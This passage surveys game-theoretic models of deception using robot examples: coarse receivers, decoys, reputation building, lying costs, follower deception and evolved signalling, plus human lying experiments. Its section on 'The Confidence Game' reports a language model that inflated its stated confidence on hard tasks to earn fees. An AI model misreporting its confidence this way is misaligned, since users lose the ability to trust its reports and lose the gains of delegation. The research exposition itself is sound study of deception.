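The receivers in *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) reason correctly, but they know only how each type of sender behaves on average over a group of situations, not how that behaviour changes from one situation to another. The paper connects their mistake with the fundamental attribution error, psychologists' name for the tendency to explain what people do by their character and neglect their situation.

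*Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026) gives the general definition. Each player groups the situations in which others act into analogy classes and expects others to behave the same way throughout a class. In an analogy-based expectation equilibrium, this expected behaviour equals the true average across the class, with each situation weighted by how often it occurs, and each player's strategy is a best response to these expectations. In Ettinger and Jehiel's version, players also update their beliefs about types by Bayes' rule, but they use these averages instead of the sender's actual strategy.

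An earlier version of the work, *Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005), illustrates this with the belief that people who look you in the eye are unlikely to be liars. In the example, manipulative people find eye contact slightly unpleasant and avoid it when nothing is at stake. They make eye contact when they want something, so the cue stops being informative in those situations. Someone who knows only how often each type makes eye contact overall will trust manipulative people too much.

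Guard robots can exploit the same error. Suppose that strong robots advance routinely on their solitary rounds, while weak ones stay put because advancing costs them 1. A share e of all the robots' decisions take place in encounters with another party, and the party knows only how often each type advances overall. If every robot advances in encounters, weak robots advance with an average frequency of e, so the party calculates

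P(strong | advance) = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8e).

When a quarter of decisions take place in encounters, the party estimates this probability at 0.5 and retreats. The true probability is still 0.2, because robots of both types always advance in encounters.

| Share of decisions made in encounters | Weak robots that advance in encounters | Party's belief in strength after an advance | True chance of strength | Party retreats from an advance | Party's average payoff |
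|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 50% | 20% | Always | 0 |
| 40% | 100% | 38% | 20% | Always | 0 |
| 80% | 62.5% | 33% | 29% | One time in three | 0.37 |
| 100% | 50% | 33% | 33% | One time in three | 0.4 |

In the first two rows, robots average 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 per encounter, more than the 1.8 they would get from the best binding policy. The party gets nothing, although it could earn 0.4 by challenging every robot.

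The deception is limited because the party's averages must be correct. When more than half of decisions occur in encounters, the party would notice the bluffing in the overall figures if every weak robot advanced. Weak robots then have to bluff less often, and on average they gain nothing from bluffing.

### A trick that works in a zero-sum game

Ettinger and Jehiel also solve a game that two players play twice. In a robot version, the robot chooses U, D or B, and its opponent chooses L or R. The table gives the number of points the robot gains and its opponent loses.

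| | Opponent plays L | Opponent plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Robot plays U | 5 | 3 |
| Robot plays D | 0 | 7 |
| Robot plays B | 5.5 | 0 |

If the robot and its opponent are both rational, they randomise, and the robot's expected payoff over the two rounds is 70/9, or about 7.8. Now suppose half the robots are rational and the other half are coarse, knowing only the opponent's average behaviour over both rounds. The opponent likewise knows only the average behaviour of each kind of robot over both rounds.

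In the equilibrium that Ettinger and Jehiel construct, all robots play U in the first round and the opponent plays L. In the second round, the opponent switches to R. Coarse robots play U again, but rational ones play D and collect 7. The opponent falls for this because it knows that coarse robots always play U and that rational ones play U half the time. After seeing U, it therefore calculates

P(coarse | U) = (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3.

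A first-round U carries no information, because both kinds of robot play it. But the opponent now expects another U with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, so its best reply is R.

The rational robot ends up with 12 points and the coarse one with 8, so the opponent loses 10 on average instead of 7.8. The rational robot sets up the trick by giving up half a point in the first round, where playing B would have earned it 5.5. A fully rational opponent would recognize the plan, play R and then L, and limit the rational robot to 3 points.

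In Ettinger and Jehiel's model, the deceived opponent maximises its payoff and applies Bayes' rule, yet it does worse than it could have guaranteed itself. In Crawford's model, only players who follow fixed rules of thumb can do that badly. The deceiver in Ettinger and Jehiel's model also does not need to commit to a binding policy.

### Different pictures of the game

Coarse receivers still know each player's options and payoffs, but players in a hypergame may disagree even about these. In *Deception Equilibrium Analysis for Three-Party Stackelberg Game with Insider*, Xin, Xu and Hong (2026) describe a hypergame as a set of subjective games, one for each player's view of the situation. In a hyper Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response within its own subjective game. They argue that hypergames suit deception better than Harsanyi's games do, because a deceiver often wants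 to mislead the victim about the options or payoffs, which violates the common-prior assumption.

Decoys are a simple example. A thief robot planning its route through a network of corridors sees one vault three steps from the entrance and another five steps away. It values a vault's contents at 10 and loses 1 for each step. Only one vault is real, and the defender decides which. The thief doesn't know that decoys exist, so it expects payoffs of 7 and 5 and goes to the nearer vault. The defender knows how the thief sees the situation and makes that vault the decoy. Each chooses a best response in the game as it sees it, but the thief gets −3 instead of the 7 it expected.

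A thief that knew one vault was a decoy would force the defender to randomise. The defender would make the nearer vault real 40% of the time, so that both routes have the same value to the thief:

0.4 × 10 − 3 = 0.6 × 10 − 5 = 1.

The thief would choose each vault half the time, and the decoy would work only half the time instead of always.

On a larger map, the defender can count the steps from each entrance to every real vault and every possible decoy site. If all the vaults look equally valuable, a decoy catches every unsuspecting thief whose entrance is closer to it than to any real vault. A decoy on the only road to the real vault therefore catches all of them. Otherwise, the defender should choose the site that covers the most entrances, or the most heavily used ones.

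Once the thief opens an empty vault, it knows its picture of the game was wrong, and the hyper Nash equilibrium does not specify what it should believe next. By contrast, Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers could collect data forever without finding an error in their averages. Assuming that a player misunderstands the game is therefore easiest to defend when the encounter happens only once or the victim never learns the outcome.

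### A leader that chooses what others believe

In a model by Xin and colleagues, a defender moves first, an insider responds, and outside attackers move last. The defender chooses an action and a false value for some feature of the game, and the others accept that value as true. It picks the pair that maximises its own payoff under the true value. The result is a deception Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist whose leader-follower model it extends.

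One of their applications is an electricity microgrid whose operator exaggerates how strictly it monitors staff. Suppose an employee can leak any fraction y of some secret data. Leaking everything pays 4, and the penalty for being caught is 10. If the employee believes that the operator detects leaks with probability θ, and the penalty is proportional to the amount leaked, the expected payoff is

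(4 − 10θ) × y.

At the true rate of 0.2, the employee gains 2 for each unit leaked and so leaks everything. If the operator makes the rate look like 0.5, the employee expects to lose 1 per unit and leaks nothing. The insider in Xin and colleagues' model responds in the same all-or-nothing way.

At exactly 0.4, the employee is indifferent. The strong version of the equilibrium resolves ties in the leader's favour, and the weak version resolves them against the leader. The difference matters if exaggerating reduces the operator's payoff, because the operator then wants the smallest exaggeration that works. In the strong version, that is 0.4. In the weak version, there is no smallest value, since 0.41 works but so does 0.401, and so on. Xin and colleagues' algorithm therefore computes an approximate solution when an exact weak equilibrium may not exist.

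The others may have to choose their actions before they can see the leader's. Xin and colleagues derive a necessary and sufficient condition under which every weak deception equilibrium is also a hyper Nash equilibrium, and a similar condition for the strong version. When the relevant condition holds, the defender does equally well whether the others respond to its action or move at the same time. But the condition does not protect the defender against suspicion. A rational employee would ignore a claim of strictness that involved no sacrifice, just as the party ignores a guard robot's message when sending it involves no sacrifice.

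### How much naivety to assume

One objection to all these models is that a modeller can produce any deception by making the receiver naive enough. In the guard-robot game, the party will retreat if it takes every advance as proof of strength and challenge if it takes every advance as proof of weakness. If the modeller can choose the party's beliefs freely, the model can fit either response and so does not explain why one of them occurred. It rules out only responses that are not optimal under any belief, such as ramming the robot with a truck.

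The objection applies most strongly to hypergames, because their definition allows players to hold any false belief. A modeler who assumes that the thief doesn't know about decoys has to base that assumption on evidence about thieves.

Models with levels of reasoning allow fewer possibilities and make testable predictions. If a separate test showed that 40% of seekers follow tracks, hiders should leave false tracks half the time and gain nothing from them. If it showed 70%, hiders should always leave false tracks and escape 70% of the time. Because level-4 seekers also follow tracks, an experimenter would have to look at seekers' reasoning or their behaviour in other games to tell which ones are credulous.

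With analogy classes, the modeller chooses how the receiver groups situations, and the equilibrium determines the averages. Jehiel compares choosing the grouping to choosing what players know in a standard game, and recommends basing it on the application. For example, if guard robots' records do not mention whether anyone was nearby, a party relying on them can learn only overall averages. An experimenter can also control the grouping. Jehiel describes an experiment with Steffen Huck and others in which people played two games and received feedback on their opponents' past behaviour, either pooled over both games or separately for each. Their choices were broadly in line with the theory. Jehiel still considers the experimental validation to be in its infancy. This experiment involved neither private information nor several stages, and deception in the two-round game requires both.

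In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) can account for behaviour in several variants of one deception game by assuming that three quarters of subjects reason coarsely. A harder test would be to use that same share to predict the amount of deception in a different game before anyone plays it.

Perfect understanding is also an assumption. Crawford points out that equilibrium requires players not only to choose rationally but also to hold correct beliefs about each other, which is a far stronger requirement. An analyst who uses equilibrium in the two-corridor game has set q to zero, and should have evidence for that value as for any other. The evidence can be direct when the receiver is a machine. Wagner and Arkin's seeker, for example, trusted tracks because they had programmed it to. A share measured among people new to the game may not hold among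 those who have already been fooled.

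## Repeated encounters: reputation, learning and evolution

A seeker that has followed one false trail may ignore the next, so a robot that will meet the same party again has to weigh what deception costs it later. Suppose a robot gains 4 by deceiving a customer today, but the customer then trusts it less, which costs the robot 1 in every later round. Let δ be the weight of each round relative to the one before. The robot's total future loss is

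δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ ÷ (1 − δ),

which reaches 4 when δ is 0.8. Honesty therefore pays only if the next round counts for at least 0.8 of the present one. The weight can represent impatience or the chance that the two will meet again. If customers discover only half of all deceptions, the expected loss halves and the threshold rises to about 0.89.

This calculation assumes there is always a chance of another round. If both sides know which round is the last, the robot has nothing to lose by deceiving in it. The customer expects this and withholds trust in that round whatever happened before, so the robot has nothing to lose by deceiving in the second-to-last round either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

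A little doubt about the other player's type can stop this unravelling. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* (2024) covers the standard example, in which an established shop faces a series of possible competitors. An ordinary shop earns less by fighting a competitor than by giving in, but there is a small probability μ that the shop is a type that always fights. The ordinary shop then gains by imitating that type, and competitors stay out until roughly the last log μ ÷ log π rounds, where π is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the payoffs. If μ is 0.01 and π is 0.5, that is fewer than seven rounds, however long the game lasts.

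### Telling the truth until a lie is worth more

A hostile sender can build a reputation in the same way, by telling the truth until lying benefits it more. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver who is unsure of a sender's motives and can judge them only by the sender's actions.

Suppose a scout robot knows each day which of two roads is safe and reports to a traveller. The traveller gains the day's stake by taking the safe road and loses it by taking the other. A friendly robot always tells the truth, while a hostile one gains whatever the traveller loses. Each evening the traveller finds out whether the report was true. The stake is 1 on the first day and 5 on the second, and 40% of robots are friendly.

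If there were only one day, hostile robots would lie just often enough to make the report worthless. With two days, a hostile robot tells the truth on the first day two times in three. The first report is then true with probability

0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8,

so the traveller follows it. After a true report, the traveller gives the robot a probability of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 of being friendly. Hostile robots always lie on the second day, so the traveller is indifferent between following the second report and doing the opposite. In equilibrium the traveller follows it 70% of the time. A hostile robot that lies at once gains 1, but it exposes itself and gets nothing on the second day. One that tells the truth loses 1 and then gains 5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 2 on average, so it also ends up with 1.

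The traveller gains 0.6 on average over the two days, compared with nothing in the one-day game, because the second day gives even hostile robots a reason to tell the truth on the first. Sobel uses this kind of incentive to justify long-term arrangements without binding contracts. But a clean record at low stakes is weak evidence of good intentions. A true report on the first day raises the probability that the robot is friendly only from 0.4 to 0.5, because hostile robots have a reason to tell the truth too. If the second stake were below 2, they would no longer have that reason, because by telling the truth on the first day they would lose 1 instead of gaining 1, and the second day could not make up the difference.

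A hostile listener can also benefit from patience. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who may have broken into a target's communications. Acting on intercepted messages would reveal the breakthrough, so the spy feigns ignorance for a while. Each quiet round makes the target less suspicious and more likely to send truthful messages, which makes striking more tempting for the spy. A long quiet period therefore does not show that nobody is listening.

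Receivers do learn from a sender that keeps its word when they expected it not to. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) study a patient player that announces each action before taking it and may be an honest type. Suppose its partners initially think there is a 1% chance that it is honest, and expect an opportunist to break its word half the time. Each kept promise doubles the odds that the player is honest, and after seven the probability is 56%. Partners therefore cannot keep expecting betrayal from a player that always keeps its word. Fudenberg and his colleagues show that, in any equilibrium, the number of periods in which an opportunist is very likely to break its word is bounded.

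### When only the sender knows what a lie costs it

Sobel's hostile robot loses its reputation with its first lie, but *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) shows how a sender can lie repeatedly without permanently losing its audience's trust.

In a hypothetical example, a maintenance robot inspects a machine part for a different owner each day. The part is worn 30% of the time. An owner gains 1 by replacing a worn part and loses 1 by replacing a sound one. The robot gains 1 from every replacement and loses c whenever its report is false. In Pei's model this penalty is psychological, but a robot's could be programmed into its objective. Every owner sees the earlier reports and whether each of those parts was worn.

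The numbers match Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor example, so a robot that could commit to the best random policy would get owners to replace 60% of parts. If it cannot commit and owners know c, it can average no more than 0.3, the same as it would get by always telling the truth. Owners cannot distinguish lies that a random policy allows from those it forbids, so to deter excessive lying they must sometimes stop trusting the robot, which cancels its gain from lying.

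The robot does better if owners don't know c. Let p be the share of worn parts and c₁ the highest cost of lying that owners consider possible. When every possible cost is below 1, the most that a very patient robot can average is

p × [1 + (c₁ − c) ÷ (2p + c₁(1 − 2p))].

For a robot that loses nothing by lying, this gives the following payoffs.

| Highest cost of lying that owners consider possible | Most that a robot with no cost of lying can average |
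|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Just below 1 | Just below 0.60 |

The robot benefits from the mere possibility that lying is costly to it, and the probability of that type does not appear in the formula. In the equilibrium that Pei constructs, all types sometimes lie during a long phase, but the type with the highest cost lies least. A lie therefore damages the robot's reputation without destroying it, and the robot can repair its reputation with a run of truthful reports and then exploit it again. Pei also proves that when there are two or more types, no type follows the ideal random policy in every round. Reputation can give the robot the same average payoff as a binding policy, but the robot's behaviour changes with its current reputation.

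A robot type with a very high cost of lying can leave the other types worse off. A type is ethical if lying costs it more than a replacement is worth. If owners already consider one ethical type possible and then begin to consider another with a still higher cost, the first type can imitate the second and enjoy its better reputation. The first type therefore needs a higher payoff to stay in its old role, which limits how often it can lie. Unethical robots then have fewer chances to lie while passing for ethical ones.

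### How confident an AI system claims to be

Owners in Pei's model always learn whether a part was worn, but someone who asks an AI system how likely it is to complete a task may learn whether the answer was honest only by giving it the task. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this with two rounds. In each, a user either does a task herself, which takes effort but always works, or pays an AI agent a smaller fee to attempt it. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. It knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic one tries to earn as many fees as possible. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how often tasks are easy for it.

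The user should delegate if the chance of success exceeds

1 − (effort − fee) ÷ value of success.

If success is worth 10, the effort 6 and the fee 2, this threshold is 0.6. Suppose the agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. For simplicity, suppose also that the user knows 40% of tasks are easy, so she is unsure only about honesty.

Universal honesty cannot be an equilibrium. If the user thought every high report was truthful, she would blame any failure on bad luck, and a strategic agent could claim high confidence for hard tasks without harming its reputation. The strategic agent's equilibrium behavior depends on how much she trusts it at the start. The table shows what would happen if strategic agents always claimed high confidence, and how often a patient one makes that claim for a hard task in equilibrium.

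| User's initial probability that the agent is honest | If strategic agents always claim high confidence | False claims by a patient strategic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | She never delegates | Irrelevant |
| 33% to 43% | She stops trusting the agent after one task, whatever the result | Sometimes |
| 43% to 85% | She stops trusting it after a failure | 19% of hard tasks at a belief of 60%, 67% at 80% |
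| Above 85% | She still trusts it after a failure | All hard tasks |

Arghal and colleagues call the last three regions exposed, fragile and robust. In the fragile region, a false claim earns the present fee but fails 70% of the time, and the agent loses the next fee when it fails. The agent inflates every report if the present fee is worth more than 0.7 times the next one. Below that threshold, it inflates only some reports, at a rate that leaves the user indifferent about trusting it again after a failure. In the exposed region, the threshold is 1.

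Within the fragile region, once the agent makes false claims only some of the time, making it more patient leads the user to forgive failures more often but does not reduce the false claims. Similarly, the party in the guard-robot game retreated more often when the penalty for bluffing rose. The agent makes more false claims when the user trusts it more, because the user is then more likely to blame a failure on bad luck.

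An agent can also gain by understating its confidence, because a user who turns it down never sees it fail. In equilibrium, this happens only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority, and only alongside false claims of high confidence. The user must then treat a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one, which makes no sense if most agents report truthfully.

Arghal and colleagues gave a language model the agent's role and told the model its true probability of success, so any false report came from incentives rather than poor self-knowledge. The user was a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly. Across 100 combinations of beliefs and patience, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. Where the theory predicts it should always inflate its confidence, it did so on 72% of hard tasks.

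The model's own predictions explain much of the gap. It chose the report with the higher estimated payoff 95% of the time, but its estimates were off. When a high report was certain to lead to delegation, it put the chance of delegation at 68% on average. It also underestimated how well its reputation would survive a failure. These errors led it to inflate its reports less, so a model that predicted users better might inflate more.

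The effect persisted when the model had to estimate its own chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. Outside the game, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and the game's incentives doubled that gap. When its stated confidence was at least 90%, its accuracy was 87% outside the game and 74% inside it.

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much users would lose from the reports measured in the first experiment. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of the gains that an honest agent would bring. A user who knew how the agent reports would recover only 29% of that loss, and so would still lose about 48% of the gains. The remaining loss is unrecoverable because the agent gives the same high report for both easy and hard tasks.

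A user can protect herself by refusing to delegate when agents are not able enough. If all agents were strategic, a trusting user would be better off without them if fewer than 64% were of the more able type. Users can also be too sceptical. When the share of more able agents is above 73%, the trusting user does better than a sophisticated one who starts with wrong beliefs about agents.

Changing the payment would address the cause, but the users in this model cannot change it. In the example above, a fee due only on success would not stop the agent from inflating, because a 30% chance of a fee is better than none. If the agent also owed a penalty of more than 3/7 of the fee for each failure, it would lose money on hard tasks on average but still profit from easy ones.

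### Teaching an opponent the wrong lesson

Reputation models assume that receivers know how each type of sender behaves and use a sender's record only to infer its type. A player can also exploit an opponent that uses the record to learn the player's payoffs. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) considers a leader that learns a follower's payoffs and then commits to a strategy. The follower knows this and can imitate a different type throughout, so that the leader chooses a strategy suited to that type.

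Suppose a defender can guard site A or site B each night, and a thief robot values the goods at A at 2 and those at B at 1. The defender loses 2 if the thief robs A and 3 if it robs B. A defender that knows the thief's values should guard A two thirds of the time and B the rest. The thief then averages 2/3 at either site, and the usual assumption is that it breaks the tie in the defender's favor by choosing A.

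If the thief acts as though it valued the sites equally, the defender learns these false values and guards A only half the time, so the thief averages 1 by going there. Pretending lowers the thief's payoff during the learning period. On nights when the defender guards A with probability 0.6, for instance, the thief would prefer A but has to go to B because a thief with equal values would.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) shows that a follower who can pretend to have any payoffs can always find the best ones to fake in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows manageably with the size of the game. Here the thief should pretend to value A at 2 and B at 3. The defender then guards A 40% of the time, and the thief averages 1.2. No pretence can do better, because guarding A 40% of the time limits the defender's loss to 1.2 whatever the thief does.

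At exactly 40%, the defender is indifferent about which site the thief robs, so the outcome depends on how ties are broken. The thief can avoid this by pretending to value B slightly less, and still get almost as much. The 2020 paper proves that a follower can always remove such ambiguity with an arbitrarily small loss.

A leader that expects imitation can choose a policy that deters it. Suppose some thieves really value both sites equally. The defender could guard A slightly *more* than half the time against any thief that appears to value them equally, which would send such thieves to B. An imitator would have to go to B too and would earn about 0.5 on average, less than the 2/3 it gets by behaving naturally. The defender now loses 1.5 instead of 1 to each genuine equal-value thief, so this policy is worthwhile only if they make up less than 40% of all thieves.

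The same kind of manipulation is possible while both players are still adjusting their actions. In gradient play, each player repeatedly changes its action in the direction that raises its own payoff. *Non-Holonomic Gradient Play* (Abdelgalil, Krstic and Poveda, 2026) studies a player that can observe another's control signals and adds a multiple of them to its own.

Take two companies that run x and y delivery robots in the same town, where each robot earns 12 − x − y. If both learn by gradient play, they settle at the Nash equilibrium, with 4 robots and earnings of 16 each. The second company learns by varying its fleet slightly and watching its earnings. Suppose the first company copies half of every such variation. When the second tries one more robot, the first adds half a robot, so earnings fall further than they otherwise would and the second concludes that expansion pays less. Learning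 now settles where

12 − 2x − y = 0 and 12 − x − 2.5y = 0,

which gives x = 4.5 and y = 3. The first company earns 20.25 and the second 13.5. The second company's measurements are all accurate. Its mistake is to attribute to its own fleet a change that its rival partly caused.

Earlier work had shown this effect for players that can adjust their actions freely in any direction. Abdelgalil and colleagues extend the result to systems such as wheeled robots, which cannot move sideways. They prove that, within a range of copying rates, learning still settles at a stable point, and they derive an approximate formula for how far that point moves. The victim would therefore see nothing unusual in how its learning converges. But the deception depends on access to the other player's control signals, so hiding those signals would prevent it.

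### Robots that evolved to mislead

Deception can also emerge when no robot plans or learns anything. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) bred the controllers of simulated robots over 500 generations. Each robot had a neural network with 30 connections, and an artificial genome, random at first, set their strengths. Colonies of ten robots searched an arena for food and had to avoid poison. Food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Robots could also emit blue light without penalty. A robot that did so near food helped others find it, but only eight could feed at once, so the newcomers might push it away.

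Floreano and colleagues compared colonies of genetically identical robots with colonies of unrelated ones. They also varied whether the next generation's genes came from the best individuals or from all the robots in the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, with 100 colonies in each run.

| Robots in a colony | Genes come from | Typical use of blue light | Effect of the lights on foraging |
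|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Best colonies | Near food in 12 runs, near poison in 8 | Better |
| Identical | Best individuals | Near food or near poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Near food or near poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Away from food | Worse |

When the robots shared genes or succeeded as a group, they had common interests, and informative signals evolved. What the signals meant depended partly on chance. In the first treatment, robots that marked food scored about 260 on average and robots that marked poison about 197, yet no population in that treatment switched systems during the last 200 generations. A single robot that changed its signal would have misled its own colony. This matches the equilibrium analysis of free messages, in which players with common interests can coordinate on more than one system, including an inferior one.

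Unrelated robots that competed as individuals evolved to light up far from food. Other robots were still attracted to blue light in 17 of the 20 runs, and colonies collected less food than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled. Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots first emitted light at random. Successful robots gathered at the food, so the light was brightest there and robots evolved to be attracted to it. Selection then favored robots that lit up elsewhere. In equilibrium, receivers should ignore such a signal, and attraction did weaken over the last 200 generations.

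*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) tested this account with unrelated, individually selected robots. When the researchers forced robots to emit light at random, the light became a reliable guide to food and robots remained attracted to it. When light emission could evolve, the information in the light peaked at generation 16 and then fell sharply as robots began to switch off their lights near food.

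The light never became completely uninformative, however, and robots remained slightly attracted to it until the end. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up near food attracted fewer competitors and lost less. Selection against lighting up near food weakened until it only balanced new mutations. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never emitted light near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. Cutting the mutation rate a hundredfold from generation 250 reduced light emission near food by a third but left the light's information content unchanged, because more robots reached the food.

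The robots thus came close to the uninformative equilibrium for opposed interests but did not reach it. Selection acts only weakly on a tiny advantage, even though such an advantage is decisive in equilibrium analysis.

### Populations that chase each other

Selection and imitation do not always bring a population close to equilibrium. *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) models senders who see a coin toss and either report it truthfully or lie, and receivers who either believe the report or assume the opposite. The sender wins if the receiver is wrong, and the receiver wins otherwise. At the only equilibrium, half of the senders lie and half of the receivers believe the report they get.

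With x the share of liars and y the share of believers, an infinite population in which more successful strategies spread follows the equations

dx/dt = S × x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and dy/dt = −R × y(1 − y)(2x − 1),

where S and R measure how much senders and receivers have at stake, meaning the difference between winning and losing. Lying spreads while most receivers are believers. Once most senders lie, disbelief spreads, which makes the truth a better way to mislead, and so on in a cycle that neither dies out nor grows. If both sides have equal stakes and start with 60% liars and 60% believers, both shares swing between 36% and 64% for ever. Averaged over a full cycle, half of senders lie and half of receivers believe, so the equilibrium correctly predicts the average but not the behaviour at most moments.

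Finite populations behave differently again. Vieira and Fontanari simulate players who copy more successful players in the same role, and are more likely to do so when the difference in payoff is larger. Chance eventually eliminates one strategy in each role, after a time roughly proportional to population size. The role with *less* at stake is more likely to win, because players with more at stake switch faster and tend to settle on a single strategy first, which the slower side can exploit. For example, if all receivers become believers while some liars remain, the liars take over.

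That outcome is not an equilibrium, since any receiver would gain by disbelieving. It lasts only because no disbelievers are left to copy. Occasional experimentation would bring them back, just as mutation kept bringing back robots that lit up near food.

How players imitate one another also affects the outcome. Capraro, Perc and Vilone (2019), in *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations*, simulated the die-rolling game from Erat and Gneezy's classification of lies. Each player acted sometimes as sender and sometimes as receiver, and players occasionally copied someone less successful. For selfish lies, most senders lied and most receivers disbelieved them, as in the game's equilibrium. Unlike in the equilibrium, the shares varied with the size of the payoffs.

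## How people respond to deceptive robots and senders

In the simulations of the die-rolling game, lying spreads whenever it earns a higher payoff than telling the truth. Human senders, however, often tell the truth when a lie would earn them more, and human receivers often believe messages they have reason to doubt. Most of the evidence for this human behavior comes from games between people. Fewer experiments use robots, and in those the researchers usually fix the robot's strategy in advance.

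### Lies between people

*Deception* (Gneezy, 2005) contrasts two extreme views of lying. Augustine and Kant held that every lie is wrong, while economic theory traditionally assumes that people are selfish and lie whenever they gain by it. In the paper's experiment, only the sender knows how two options would divide money between the sender and a receiver, and the option that is better for one is always worse for the other. The sender tells the receiver, truthfully or not, which option would earn the receiver more, and the receiver then picks one.

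| Sender's gain from a successful lie | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% |

A selfish sender who expected to be believed would lie in all three cases. A fixed dislike of lying, like the cost in Kartik's model, can explain why many senders didn't, but not why lying fell by half when the receiver had more to lose, because the lie and the sender's gain stayed the same. Gneezy also let other people divide the money without sending a message. In the same three cases, 66%, 42% and 90% took the option that was better for themselves, so fewer people would lie for the money than would take it openly.

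About 78% of receivers followed the message. Averaged over the three cases, 35% of messages were lies, so following them was the better policy. But the receivers did not know the amounts and could not tell that the sender's interests opposed theirs. The argument that receivers should ignore free messages assumes they know about this conflict, so the experiment is better evidence about senders' motives than about equilibrium.

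Later researchers varied who gains from the lie. *Gender differences in lying in sender-receiver games* (Capraro, 2018) pooled 8,728 decisions from 65 versions of sender-receiver games run by 14 research groups.

| Type of lie available | Decisions | Men who told the truth | Women who told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4,161 | 36% | 44% |
| Mutually beneficial | 1,627 | 26% | 29% |
| Altruistic | 2,940 | 76% | 83% |

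More than a quarter of senders told the truth even when a lie would have benefited both sides. Most also refused to lie when only the receiver would gain, but honesty paid the sender more in those cases. In all the cases where only the receiver would gain, the lie increased the total money but divided it less equally, so a preference for equality could also have favoured the truth.

These averages are hard to compare with equilibrium predictions because the games differ. In some games, the sender's message alone determines the payment, so a selfish sender would tell every profitable lie. In others, the receiver can disbelieve the message, so the sender's best choice depends on whether the sender expects to be believed.

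Sutter (2009), in *Deception Through Telling the Truth?!*, found that many senders told the truth because they expected the receiver to do the opposite of what the message recommended. Sutter classifies this as deception. It also counts as deception under Sobel's definition if the sender expects a lie to leave the receiver closer to the truth. A study that counts only false messages would record these senders as honest. Capraro notes that researchers introduced the version with a passive receiver to avoid this problem, but this version also removes the strategic interaction that equilibrium describes.

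A sender who tells the truth hoping not to be believed reasons like the level-3 hider, who leaves true tracks for a seeker who expects false ones. This plan usually fails when most receivers follow the message, as 78% did in Gneezy's experiment.

### Messages that reveal more than they should

The equilibrium of the delivery robot's free messages gives a more precise prediction, because both sides know how far their interests differ. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-yi Wang tested a game of this kind in a 2006 study. A sender saw a number and sent a message about it, and a receiver then chose an action. The sender wanted a higher action than was best for the receiver, and both knew by how much.

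Messages conveyed less information when senders' and receivers' interests differed more, as the theory predicts. But senders revealed more than they would in even the most informative equilibrium, and receivers relied on the messages more than they would in equilibrium. Economists call this overcommunication.

Limited reasoning can make senders more informative than they would be in equilibrium. Suppose the delivery robot tries to mislead the dispatcher by overstating its charge by 0.1. If the dispatcher subtracts 0.1 from the report, the dispatcher learns the exact charge, whereas in equilibrium the dispatcher would learn only whether the charge was above or below 0.3. A dislike of lying can have a similar effect by keeping claims close to the truth.

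The two explanations lead to different expectations for robots. A robot has no aversion to lying unless its designers build in a penalty, so people who expect it to have human scruples would trust its messages too much. But a robot that reasons only one step ahead would still send messages that a careful receiver could decode.

### Motion towards the wrong goal

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, studied how people interpret a robot that moves towards one of several visible goals. They first asked six novices and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a simple robot on a screen. In 67% of the novices' paths, the robot headed conspicuously for the wrong goal before turning to the right one. Another 14% alternated between goals, and about 5% stayed ambiguous until late.

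Their robot plans such paths with a model of the observer. The observer expects efficient movement, so a goal becomes less plausible as the path becomes a longer detour on the way to it. For each goal, the model calculates

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−detour),

where the detour is the cost of the path so far, plus the cheapest way to finish from there, minus the cheapest way to reach the goal from the start.

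Suppose a robot arm's shortest path to either of two bottles is 10 units long. The arm has moved 6 units and is now 5 from the left bottle and 8 from the right, so its detour is 1 unit if it is going to the left bottle and 4 if it is going to the right. If both bottles were equally likely at first, the odds of left are now e³, or about 20 to 1, and the observer is 95% sure that the robot is going to the left bottle. A deceptive robot whose goal is the right bottle chooses the path that keeps the observer's probability of "right" as low as possible for as long as possible.

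This observer updates its beliefs but is not a strategic player, because the formula leaves out the possibility that the robot is trying to mislead. The observer resembles the seeker who follows any tracks it finds.

Dragan and colleagues tested the paths on people recruited online. Each person watched one clip, which stopped partway, and named the goal they thought the robot was heading for. With 234 people, they compared a straight path with three exaggerated ones, made by the model, the animator and a novice. All three exaggerated paths misled more people than the straight one. Near the end, 65% of viewers recognised the true goal from the model's path, because its smooth curve revealed the turn early. The novice's path misled people for longer because the robot hovered around the wrong goal.

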